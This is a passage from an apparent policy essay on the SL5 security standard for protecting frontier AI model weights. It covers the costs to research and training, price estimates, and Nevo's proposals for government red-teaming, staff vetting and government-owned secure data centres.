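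Well-designed interfaces could reduce this conflict, because a researcher who can run experiments on a model does not need a copy of it. But some work does not fit a fixed interface. People who study a model's inner workings try many small variations in an afternoon, and under the draft SL5 standard each new program would have to be tested and signed first. The draft would allow quick experiments elsewhere on the isolated network, but without direct access to the weights.

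Training a model across several sites might become impossible, because the sites normally need to exchange data continually, and far more of it than the cap would allow. A developer with computing power spread across many data centres could then use only part of it for its largest protected model. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that for some kinds of training, sites could exchange updates once a day on physical drives, but they call the idea speculative.

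Nevo estimates that full-scale SL5 data centres would cost tens of billions of dollars. That is a huge sum for a security project, but $30 billion would be under 4% of the roughly $800 billion that Anthropic has committed to spending on computing power. Delay may be a bigger problem than the expense, since chip makers need years to build in new protections and a competitor could use that time to get ahead.

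### Whether the state should help

RAND thinks reaching SL5 will probably require help from national security agencies. The best argument for this is that agencies have powers that companies lack. A private employer cannot search government records to vet an applicant, and state privacy laws in California and Illinois may limit how closely it can monitor staff. The strongest American encryption equipment is available only to the government and its contractors. Agencies also know about attacks that have never become public.

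Nevo wants the NSA, the CIA and the military's Cyber Command to attack important AI systems every three months, using zero-days, physical break-ins and insiders' credentials. This would test defences against state methods that commercial testers cannot reproduce. He cites nuclear regulation as a precedent for special legal rules on staff screening. He also proposes that the government own the most secure data centres and run them in partnership with companies, much as it runs its national laboratories.

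He argues that the country could develop the tools now and decide later whether to use them, so AI development would not have to slow down. This argument is persuasive for research and testing, which are useful whatever happens. It is less persuasive for data centres, because a government that had spent tens of billions on them would be under pressure to make developers move into them.

State help has drawbacks that Nevo's proposal does not resolve. The agencies have lost hacking tools of their own. Clearance rules could exclude many of the foreign citizens who build the models. An agency that finds a way into a developer's network might be tempted to keep it secret for later use, as the NSA did with EternalBlue. A government that owns the building where the weights are stored gains leverage over who may use them.

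These objections are strongest against government ownership. Developers have the money to build secure sites themselves, so the case for public funding is weak. But they have no good substitute for government background checks, threat intelligence or realistic attack tests, and an agency can provide those without taking custody of a model. An independent body could also receive the test results, so that the agency could not keep a flaw secret.

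Nevo's smaller proposal, a pilot site that runs models but does not train them, would be a sensible place to start. It would show how much SL5 measures slow people down before anyone paid for a full-scale version. It could also host a model found after training to be too dangerous for its developer's ordinary data centres.
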